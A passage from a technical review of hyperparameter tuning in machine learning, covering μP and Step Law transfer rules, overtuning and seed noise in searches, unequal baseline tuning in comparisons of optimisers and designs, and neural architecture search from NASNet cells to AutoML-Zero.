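Here n₀ is the width of the proxy, and σ and η₀ come from a search on the proxy. If the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the learning rate falls to a sixteenth of its value, for example from 0.008 to 0.0005. The initial standard deviation falls to a quarter. Most software already follows the variance rule, so only the learning-rate rule is new for these layers. The embeddings keep the same learning rate at every width, but the output layer and the attention mechanism need different changes.

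Yang and colleagues tested the method on a translation model with 40 million parameters. With the same computation, they could run five random trials on the full model or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median BLEU score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer from the proxy. When they copied the proxy's settings without μP, training diverged. Direct tuning did slightly better with equal numbers of trials, so the proxy's advantage came from allowing more trials with the same computation.

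Their largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The settings came from a random search on a 40-million-parameter proxy with a width of 256, which took 7% as much compute as training the target. The target reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. This comparison is less clean than the translation test because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision because its training kept diverging. These differences may account for some of the improvement.

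### Settings that need more than a width rule

The theory behind μP covers width. Yang and colleagues also found fairly stable optima across depth, batch size and training time, but excluded weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). These limit overfitting, so their best values depend on the amount of data as well as on the model. Later work has found further limits:

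- **Depth.** In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which proposes a rival method, μP transferred well across width but not to a much deeper model, which underfitted.
- **Training length.** *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compared runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. Longer runs favoured lower peak learning rates, although the best rate transferred across width.
- **Batch size.** Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that an unadjusted learning rate did not transfer between batch sizes.

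Mlodozeniec and colleagues combined corrections for all three with μP. Let the target be m_N times as wide as the proxy, with m_B times the batch size and m_D times the training tokens. In one version of their rules, which handles depth by shrinking each layer's contribution, the learning rate for hidden weights is

η = η₀ × (1/m_N) × √(m_B/m_D)

For a target model 8 times as wide as the proxy, with 4 times the batch size and 100 times the data, the learning rate η is η₀ × 1/8 × 1/5, or one fortieth of the proxy's. The weight decay is multiplied by m_N√(m_B/m_D), which is 1.6 here.

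μP may owe more of its success to weight decay than its original theory suggested. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay keeps update sizes similar across widths. The paper concludes that μP acts mainly like a warmup, an initial period of lower learning rates, and that a modified warmup schedule can largely replace it.

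Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, studied how to predict the weight decay itself. They use the quantity

τ = B/(ηδD)

where B is the batch size in tokens, δ is the weight decay and D is the total number of training tokens. Roughly, τ is the fraction of training over which the weights retain the effect of an update. For a fixed model and data size, the best δ is proportional to B. When the model and data grow, the best τ follows a power law in D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. The rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave τ unchanged. The two therefore agree if data and parameters grow in proportion, but not if the target trains on many more tokens per parameter than the proxy.

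### Step Law, a formula fitted to a large grid

A fitted formula does not require changes to the network. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained more than 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU-hours, to find how the best peak learning rate and batch size depend on scale. Their result, called Step Law, is

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. The best learning rate falls as the model grows and rises with the amount of data, while the best batch size depends only on the data. (One sentence in the paper has the learning rate increasing with N, which contradicts the negative exponent.)

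The models used for the fit had 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Li and colleagues kept the combination of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens out of the fit and ran a grid of 120 learning-rate and batch-size combinations on it. The formula's settings gave a loss 0.094% above the best on the grid. Three earlier formulas were 0.93% to 0.95% above it. (The paper's introduction prints Step Law's error as 0.94%, but its table has 0.94 per thousand, which matches the other figure.)

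A prediction for 6.51 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens shows how to use the formula:

η = 1.79 × (6.51 × 10⁹)^(−0.713) × (10¹⁰)^0.307 ≈ 0.00021

B = 0.58 × (10¹⁰)^0.571 ≈ 297,000 tokens

Li and colleagues trained a model of this size with the settings from Step Law, a learning rate of 0.000212 and a batch of 294,912 tokens (144 sequences of 2,048). It reached a loss of 2.2700, compared with 2.2891 and 2.4352 for the settings from two other formulas. They did not run a grid at this size, so the test does not show how close Step Law's settings were to the optimum.

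Li and colleagues also trained eight models of different shapes, each with 430 million parameters. Although they concluded that shape hardly matters, the best learning rate was 0.0014 to 0.0020 for the two models 1,280 wide and 0.00098 for all three that were 2,048 wide, which is roughly the fall with width that μP predicts. Step Law's value of 0.0014 is a reasonable compromise for these shapes, but it might need correcting for an unusually wide or narrow model.

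The formula works less well outside its fitted range. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested it on models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters. The formula's learning rates were too high by a median factor of four. A power law still described the best settings, and the best batch size still did not depend on N, but the exponents were different. The exponent for N was −0.508 instead of −0.713, so the two predictions diverge by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold change in model size. They used one seed, simple children's stories as data and a different warmup, so size may not explain the whole discrepancy.

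### Where the methods disagree

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared a fitted formula of their own with an extended version of μP. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many subnetworks. They fitted the formula on models of 0.55 to 3 billion parameters, and for μP they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy model. The target models had 4 and 12 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

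The formula outperformed μP at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model tuned with the formula scored 43.51% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 42.23% for the one tuned with μP. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to QK-norm, a newer component that limits the size of attention scores. Wide models with ordinary initialisation remained stable with QK-norm, but the instability that μP was designed to prevent returned when they removed it.

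Zhou and colleagues also found almost no benefit from giving the embeddings, router, hidden layers and output layer separate learning rates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, whose models also used QK-norm, found a large benefit from tuning parts of the network separately. At 50 million parameters, a model with shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match one with separate settings. But Zhou and colleagues tuned only four learning rates, one at a time, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned several settings, including weight decay and initialisation, for 13 types of component.

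The methods also disagree about what to do when the amount of data grows. The table shows the change each recommends for ten times as much data and the same model:

| Method | Change in batch size | Change in learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step Law | × 3.7 | × 2.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | None | × 0.45 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | None | × 0.32 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | × 3.7 | × 0.61 |

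Part of the conflict comes from batch size. Zhou and colleagues fixed it at 4 million tokens, whereas in Step Law it grows with the data, and larger batches allow higher learning rates. But if the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, a batch 3.7 times as large would raise Zhou's factor only from 0.45 to about 0.86, still far from 2.0. The schedules also differ. Step Law assumes that the learning rate falls to 0.00001 by the end of training, while Zhou and colleagues fitted their formula to training at a constant rate. The learning rate from one method therefore shouldn't be combined with the batch size from another.

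The approaches can be combined consistently. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) sets the learning rate for large mixture-of-experts models trained on trillions of tokens by using μP to transfer the rate across width, then a fitted law to adjust it for the number of tokens. Its experiments increased width and sparsity (the share of experts that each token skips) together, so they do not show whether the rate transfers when only sparsity changes. Experts also receive different numbers of tokens, which gives them different effective batch sizes and perhaps different best learning rates.

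### What to check at intermediate size

Before the full run, a practitioner should test the predicted learning rate on models between the proxy and the target in size. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with a tenth of each needs about 1% of the target's computation. Three runs at that size, at half, one and two times the predicted rate, would add about 3%. If one of the outer rates gives clearly better results, the prediction is already off and will probably be worse at full size. Repeating the test at a second intermediate size shows whether the error is growing.

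These models should differ from the proxy in the same ways the target does. If the target will be deeper and train on more tokens per parameter, a test that only increases width will miss the most likely failures. The optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data mixture should match the final run. Li and colleagues found that changing only the final learning rate, from 0.00001 to a tenth of the peak, lowered the best peak learning rate.

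μP also needs a check for programming errors, since one wrong scaling factor can spoil the transfer. A cheap test is to train several widths for a few steps and measure how much each layer's output changes, which should be about the same at every width. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) goes further for three architectures. It tests a full grid of learning rates and widths with two seeds and confirms that the best rate stays the same.

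### What a search on small models can settle

When settings transfer reliably, a search can use any of the earlier methods to run hundreds of trials on the proxy with a small fraction of the computation needed to train the target. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used an evolutionary search on models of 50 million parameters because many configurations made training diverge abruptly, which made random search very inefficient and hampered standard Bayesian optimisation. They then used the settings, without further tuning, in a run with about 600 times the computation. The separately tuned settings still gave a 1.32-fold speed-up there, much less than the 2.3-fold speed-up on the small model.

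The configuration that performs best on the proxy must also be among the best on the target, though the two models' losses do not have to match. Yang and colleagues call it surprising that the best hyperparameters stop changing at a fairly small width while the loss keeps improving as the model gets wider. They had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

Some options rank differently in small and large runs because the best choice depends on the training budget. In autoresearch, a search over DEPTH and ASPECT_RATIO finds the model size that learns most in five minutes, and a longer run would favour a larger model. Dropout that helps a small model trained repeatedly on little data may slow learning in a large model that sees each text once. A developer can compare the leading options at two or three model sizes and carry over only those whose order stays the same, or fit a formula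 if the best value changes steadily with size.

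## Measuring what tuning gained and checking that the gain is real

A search nearly always returns a better score than the default configuration's, even if it found nothing useful. To measure what tuning gained, a researcher has to compare the chosen configuration with a sensible alternative, using data and training runs that played no part in the choice.

### Gains over default settings

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, defined the tunability of an algorithm on a dataset as

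d = R(default) − R(best)

where R is the expected error on new data and "best" is the best configuration for that dataset. They used about 2.5 million random trials of six algorithms on 38 two-class datasets to fit models that predict the score of any configuration, and searched those models for the best one. They also looked for better defaults, meaning single configurations that do well on average, and tested them on datasets that had not influenced the choice. The table gives average gains in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

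| Algorithm | Total gain over the package default | Part from a better default | Part from tuning to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a penalised linear model) | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Decision tree | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
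| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

Without any search on the new dataset, a better default captures 60% of the gain for XGBoost but only 14% for support vector machines, because their best settings differ more between datasets. The total gains are closer to upper limits than to typical results, since a real search has a limited budget and may miss the best configuration. *To tune or not to tune?* (2021), which covers 200 datasets, also ranks support vector machines and gradient boosting among the most tunable algorithms and random forests among the least.

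In reinforcement learning, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) derives new default hyperparameters from earlier searches. Full tuning still does better, because the hyperparameters that matter and their best values vary between environments.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) ran a larger comparison on 51 datasets of tabular data (data in rows and columns). For most models, they tested the default configuration and 200 random ones. They also combined the predictions of several configurations from each search into a weighted average, called an ensemble. They rated the results with Elo, a chess rating system in which a lead of Δ points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

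| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM (neural network) | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |

By this formula, tuned LightGBM should beat its own default on about 80% of datasets, while tuned CatBoost should beat its default on only 56%. CatBoost's default already scores almost as high as tuned LightGBM, and the difference is within the margin of error. Training the default takes about 7 seconds per thousand rows, compared with 417 for the LightGBM search. Switching to a model with better defaults can therefore be a much faster alternative to tuning.

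RealMLP gains 103 points from tuning and another 220 from ensembling, so keeping only the best model from a search may lose much of the search's benefit. However, RealMLP's ensemble takes about 21 times as long to make predictions.

Elo measures how often one model beats another but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best method's error was than each model's on each dataset. The average gap was 13.3% for default LightGBM and 9.0% after tuning. For CatBoost it fell only from 9.0% to 7.8%. For random forests it fell from 21.0% to 15.9%, even though their gain in AUC was tiny. A small absolute gain can be a large relative one when AUC is already high, since raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 removes a fifth of the remaining error.

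Some newer models need no tuning. Tabular foundation models, pretrained on many datasets, make predictions for a new dataset without further training. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison on 142 datasets, they match or beat tuned models on many datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and neural networks still do better on larger datasets and on predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

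*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Tuning and retraining the selected models took 95% of the roughly 5,300 hours of computing, and the default configurations took the other 5%.

### Why the best score is too good

Suppose a search tries 100 configurations that all have the same true loss μ, and that noise with standard deviation σ affects each score independently. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability that at least one score is lower than μ − tσ is

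1 − (1 − Φ(−t))^100

where Φ(−t) is the probability for a single score. The result reaches one half at t ≈ 2.46, and the best score is on average about 2.5σ below μ. If the true loss is 0.991 BPB and σ is 0.001, the best configuration will score about 0.9885. Retraining it with a new seed will on average give 0.991 again. The expected error is about 1.5σ for 10 configurations and 3.2σ for 1,000. A research agent that keeps rerunning the same code until the score improves gains from noise in the same way.

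Usually the configurations do differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true losses, also normally distributed. The best of 100 scores then lies about 2.5√(τ² + σ²) below the average, and the share of this lead that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ equals σ, the winning configuration appears to lead the average by 3.5σ, but only half of that lead is real. If τ is three times σ, 90% of the lead is real. The configuration with the best score therefore still tends to be a good one, but its score overstates how good it is.

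Retraining with fresh seeds removes only part of the noise. A configuration can also happen to suit the examples in the validation data, and it keeps this advantage through every retraining, so only new data can reveal it. By contrast, an unusually easy validation set improves every score and has little effect on the choice of configuration.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of random seeds. They tuned small language models with searches that needed thousands of trials, then retrained the best configurations with new seeds. The original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. If all the configurations tried had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap of more than three standard deviations, so most of the difference between good and bad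 trials probably came from the configurations rather than the seeds.

### How often a search ends up worse than it started

An inflated score does no harm if the search still picks the right configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the cases in which it does not. They followed the current leader of each search, the configuration with the best validation score so far. A search has overtuned if an earlier leader had a lower test error than the final one. They express the loss as a fraction of the improvement that was available:

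relative overtuning = (final leader's test error − best leader's test error) / (first configuration's test error − best leader's test error)

For example, suppose the first configuration has a test error of 30%, a later leader 20% and the final leader 22%. Relative overtuning is then 2/10, or 0.2. If the final leader's error were 32%, relative overtuning would be 1.2. Any value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

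Schneider and colleagues calculated this for searches in seven public collections:

| Collection | Datasets or tasks | Trials per search | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | 4 | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | 35 | 2,000 | Very little |
| PD1 | 18 | 1,300 or more | Very little |
| WDTB | 45 | About 400 | Strongest when accuracy was the score |
| TabZilla | 176 | About 29 | Stronger with two classes than with more |
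| TabRepo | 175 | 30 or more | In over half of searches |
| Reshuffling | 10 | 500 | In over half of searches |

Across all the collections, about 60% of searches did not overtune at all, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the available improvement. In about 10% of searches, the final configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried. This share was above 15% for TabRepo and Reshuffling.

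These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001. In those searches there was little to gain, and the final choice could easily have been worse than the first. Most of the searches also started from a random configuration, and a well-chosen default is harder to beat, so the risk of ending up worse than such a default may be higher than 10%. But test scores are noisy too, so some earlier leaders will look better than the final one by luck, which exaggerates overtuning.

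In the Reshuffling collection, which varied the conditions systematically, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced the odds of overtuning by about 47%. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, or folds, uses each in turn for validation and averages the scores. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduced the odds by about 38% compared with a single validation split. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the increase levelled off before the 500th trial. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but less severely.

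*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on a remedy for overtuning. Search is still worthwhile, because even one that overtunes slightly can find a configuration much better than the one it started from.

### Checking a gain step by step

The test data must stay untouched until the final configuration is fixed. If a researcher tunes further after seeing a disappointing test result, the test data become validation data. In practice, this may do little harm. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions that found little overfitting despite repeated use of the same public test data.

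The test set must also be large enough to detect the gain. With 1,000 examples and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so a one-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance. Testing both configurations on the same examples helps, because hard examples then affect both. In *TabPrep* (2026), tuning lowered LightGBM's error on a health-insurance dataset from 4,620 to 4,529, with a spread of more than 500 around each figure. We can't tell from those averages alone whether tuning helped. Comparing the tuned and untuned models on each test split would be more informative.

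If the dataset is too small to spare a good test set, nested cross-validation lets every example serve as test data once:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and hold one out.
2. Run the whole search on the other four, using cross-validation within them to score each configuration.
3. Train the chosen configuration on those four folds and test it on the fifth.
4. Repeat with each outer fold held out, and average the five test scores.

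With 100 configurations and five inner folds, this takes 2,500 training runs plus five final ones. The average measures the whole search procedure, because the search may pick a different configuration in each outer fold. To get a model to use, the researcher runs the search once more on all the data. Erickson and colleagues used 30 outer splits and eight inner folds for their smallest datasets, so each model with 201 configurations needed 48,240 training runs per dataset. When they replaced the inner cross-validation with a single validation split, every model looked much weaker and the rankings changed.

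After the search, the researcher retrains the finalists and the default with several fresh seeds and leaves out the scores used to select the finalists. With n runs of each configuration, the standard error of the difference between two averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. If the true gain equals σ, it is two standard errors with eight runs of each configuration, which gives only about an even chance of passing the usual 5% significance test. Sixteen runs raise the chance to about 80%. A gain half as large needs four times as many runs for the same chance.

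The researcher should fix the number of runs and the threshold before starting the reruns, as with the eight-run rule in the speedrun experiments described later. Adding seeds until the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely, and so does testing several finalists. If five configurations with no real improvement each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Using a 1% threshold for each test brings this back to about 5%. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons in this way and found no significant differences among their ten highest-ranked models.

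Finally, the researcher reports how many trials the search ran, including failed trials, abandoned searches and tuning by hand. A lead of 2.5σ from a single planned trial is strong evidence, but chance alone would produce the same lead in a search of 100 trials. A time limit can stop a search before it runs every planned trial. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues allowed up to 100 configurations per search but also set a time limit, so they report how many each model completed.

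### When a new method's rival gets less tuning

Even a statistically significant difference between two methods can come from unequal tuning, because researchers often tune their own method carefully but copy the other method's settings from an older paper.

In 2017, Melis and colleagues showed how much this mattered for language models. They compared the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a cell found by automated search, tuning all three with the same Bayesian optimiser. The table gives perplexity on a standard collection of news text for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is an exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

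| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Automatically designed cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues regard a difference of 1.0 as statistically robust, but the LSTM's lead over the automatically designed cell depends partly on depth. They tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers, and the other cell with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the other cell 59.7. On a second collection, taken from Wikipedia, the one-layer LSTM did clearly better, scoring 65.9 to the other cell's 69.8. When they reused the settings tuned on the news text, the same LSTM's score on the Wikipedia text worsened to 76.3.

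Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found the same problem in research on optimisers. Many papers claimed that a new optimiser trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several used AdamW with settings from GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning that learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as was claimed for most of the new optimisers.

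Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers equally. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, accepted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing improved. Copying settings between optimisers would have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the Lion optimiser. They repeated the full procedure for six combinations of model size and data, then used fitted formulas to set the hyperparameters for 1.2-billion-parameter models.

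Speed-up here is the number of training tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the other optimiser used. The highest speed-up was 1.4, reached at 130 million parameters by optimisers such as Muon, which transform the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. Their speed-up fell to about 1.3 at 300 to 520 million parameters and to only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, with the largest amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten standard tests and Muon 66.98%.

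Even 1.1 may overstate the practical benefit, because the measure counts tokens rather than time. Wen and colleagues say that good code keeps the extra computation per step below 10%, but an overhead close to that would cancel the gain. They did not test larger models, but their fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction is a long extrapolation from 16 runs.

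The optimisers' ranking also depends on the training conditions. Semenov and colleagues, in another 2025 comparison, found that two refinements of AdamW outperformed Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, and Wen's used at least 400,000. Comparing the optimisers partway through training can also reverse their ranking, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls.

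Methods given the same number of trials may still be tuned unequally. A method with more hyperparameters needs a longer search, and a method's inventors may know which narrow ranges to try. A fairer comparison gives each method its own search space and the same total computation, then plots the best result against the amount of tuning. The plot shows whether the new method wins with five trials, with a hundred, or only after more tuning than most users can do.

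## Searching for architectures and learning algorithms

The searches described so far choose values for a design that people have already written. In autoresearch, for example, DEPTH sets how many layers the model has, but no setting changes what a layer computes. Researchers have widened the search, first to the structure of the network, called its architecture, and then to the program that trains it. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) treats architecture search as a special case of hyperparameter optimisation. Architecture search also has to deal with seed noise and trials that need a lot of computation, but its result depends even more on what people decide to leave fixed.

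### A search space built from cells

A large image classifier has too many layers for a search to choose each one separately. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) therefore used the NASNet search space in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. In this space, the program designs only two small building blocks, called cells, and the network is a stack of copies of them. The normal cell preserves the size of the image passing through it, and the reduction cell shrinks it.

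Each cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it. To design a cell, the program goes through these steps:

1. Pick one of the available results and an operation to apply to it.
2. Pick a second result and operation in the same way.
3. Add the two outputs, which makes a new result available to later steps.
4. Repeat until there are five new results, then join the unused ones to form the cell's output.

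The eight operations include leaving the input unchanged, taking the average or maximum of each small patch, and several kinds of convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

The first new result has two possible inputs to draw on and the fifth has six, so the number of ways to describe one cell is

(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 8¹⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴

A pair of cells has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible descriptions, although many of them give equivalent networks. The space contains only stacks of cells made from eight operations that people already knew worked well on images. People also set the number of cells, the number of filters and the whole training recipe by hand.

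### Ageing evolution

Real and colleagues searched this space with a variant of tournament selection that they called ageing evolution. It starts by training 100 random architectures, which form the population, and then repeats one cycle:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the population. The most accurate becomes the parent.
2. Copy the parent's architecture and make one random change, either to an operation or to the input it receives. (In 5% of cycles, the copy stays unchanged.)
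3. Train the child from scratch for 25 epochs, or passes through the training data, and measure its validation accuracy.
4. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest model, however good it is.

The usual version removes the worst model in the sample instead, so a model with a lucky score can survive for the whole search, as it can with elitism. With ageing, every model disappears after 100 cycles. Its architecture can last longer only if the model's descendants inherit it, and each descendant has to train well again. On a toy problem whose only difficulty was noisy scores, ageing evolution did better than the usual version.

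The method also has no generations, so a machine can start the next cycle as soon as it finishes a model, without waiting for the other machines to finish.

### Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search

At the time, the leading method of architecture search was reinforcement learning. A neural network called the controller generates an architecture one choice at a time. A model with that architecture is then trained, and its accuracy is the controller's reward.

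Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each run trained 20,000 models on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days. Evolution found accurate models sooner, reaching half of its final improvement in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took. By the end, the two methods had found similarly accurate models, and both beat random search. The evolved models also needed less computation to classify an image than those from reinforcement learning.

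The best evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, had a test error of 3.34%, compared with 3.41% for NASNet-A, the best earlier result from reinforcement learning, at about the same size. The difference is seven of the 10,000 test images. Real and colleagues then enlarged the network and trained it on ImageNet, where it reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for NASNet-A and 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in their comparison. A version with 469 million parameters, more than five times as many as the first enlarged network, set a record of 83.9%, but people had chosen that increase in size.

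AmoebaNet-A was the first evolved classifier to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet. Evolution also beat random search, and that comparison was better controlled because both methods used the same code, training recipe and number of models. The hand-designed networks came from other papers and were trained with different recipes.

### Random search as a stronger rival

By 2019, newer methods had reduced the computation needed for a search to a few GPU-days. They train one large network that contains all the candidate operations, and each architecture uses part of this network and shares its weights. ENAS chooses among these architectures by reinforcement learning. DARTS gives each operation an adjustable strength, tunes the strengths by gradient descent and keeps the strongest operations.

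Li and Talwalkar compared these methods with two kinds of random search in the search spaces that DARTS used. One was a form of successive halving that kept the best quarter in each round. The other trained shared weights on random architectures, used the weights to score thousands more, and retrained the best from scratch. The table shows perplexity on news text and error on CIFAR-10. Lower is better for both.

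| Method | News text | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random search, as reported in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |

The random search in the DARTS paper looked weak because it tried only 8 architectures on text and 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar used early stopping to try more than 300 on text and 700 on images with about the same computation as DARTS.

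Li and Talwalkar's results show that most of the apparent advantage of specialised methods had come from a weak baseline, but not that random search was better than DARTS. A second run of the shared-weights version on text, with new seeds, scored 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six runs on images averaged 2.92% error, slightly worse than DARTS. They had also tuned this version, trying four settings on text and five on images, and they compared the image settings by test error, which favours it a little. On text, a hand-designed LSTM with an improved output layer scored 54.4, better than any of the searched designs, although the same output layer would probably have improved those too.

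Published results were also hard to check. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers that introduced new search methods at leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Short training runs were another source of error. Of the four architectures from their DARTS runs on CIFAR-10, the one that ranked first after 100 epochs ranked last after 600.

### How much the training recipe and search space explained

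Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, asked how much of a published gain came from the search at all. For eight methods and five image collections, they trained eight architectures found by the search and eight drawn at random from the same space, using the same recipe. They measured

relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

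This test is easy to pass because it compares a search with the average random architecture, not the best of several. Even so, the architectures found by search did worse in 13 of the 40 comparisons. Only one method, a refinement of DARTS, did better on all five collections.

The training recipe made a much larger difference. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with increasingly sophisticated recipes. The best recipe raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points over the simplest, while the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Part of the recipe's gain came from extra computation, because the best recipe used wider networks and trained them for 1,500 epochs instead of 600. The best random architecture reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record.

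Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with its usual recipe. The worst scored 96.18%, the best 97.56% and the average 97.03%. When they retrained 32 architectures with a second seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average, and about a quarter of all pairs changed order. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the variance in accuracy came from differences between the architectures rather than from the seed. The best of the 214 would therefore beat the average by about 0.4 points after retraining, so a search of this space could gain little over picking an architecture at random.

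Replacing the chosen operations with deliberately clumsy ones, including very large filters, lowered the average by only 0.18 points. People had designed the overall arrangement of cells so well that almost anything placed inside them worked. The experiment covers one search space and one easy data set. It explains why random search was so hard to beat there, but it does not show that architecture never matters.

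### What became of architecture search

Li and Talwalkar had called for benchmarks that need less computation, so that researchers could repeat their searches enough times to compare them properly. Researchers responded with shared collections of results. A tabular benchmark stores the outcome of training every architecture in a small search space, and a surrogate benchmark uses a fitted model to predict outcomes in a larger one. A search program gets each score from the benchmark instead of training a network. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), which combines such collections, notes that they allow researchers to simulate a search on an ordinary processor with little computation. However, a search can only find architectures that the benchmark covers.

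By 2025, researchers were also using language models to propose architectures. *LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) lists several such methods alongside older ones and notes that most had addressed simple tasks such as image classification. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) and *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) use language-model agents to run the search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues for using the language model as only one component of a conventional search.

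The search space also changed form. *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) contrasts DARTS and similar methods, which choose among fixed structures and train each result from scratch, with later systems in which a language model edits source code. The paper's own search leaves a trained model's weights unchanged and looks for useful programs that run the model's layers repeatedly. The cell experiments are therefore mainly of historical interest as methods, but the same questions about baselines, training recipes and search spaces apply to their successors.

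### AutoML-Zero: programs from basic operations

In the cell-based spaces, people supplied the layers, the optimiser and the loss. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to supply almost none of the design. Each candidate in their search is a program with three parts: `Setup` prepares the memory, `Predict` computes an output from an example, and `Learn` can change the memory after seeing the correct answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number, which excludes derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning.

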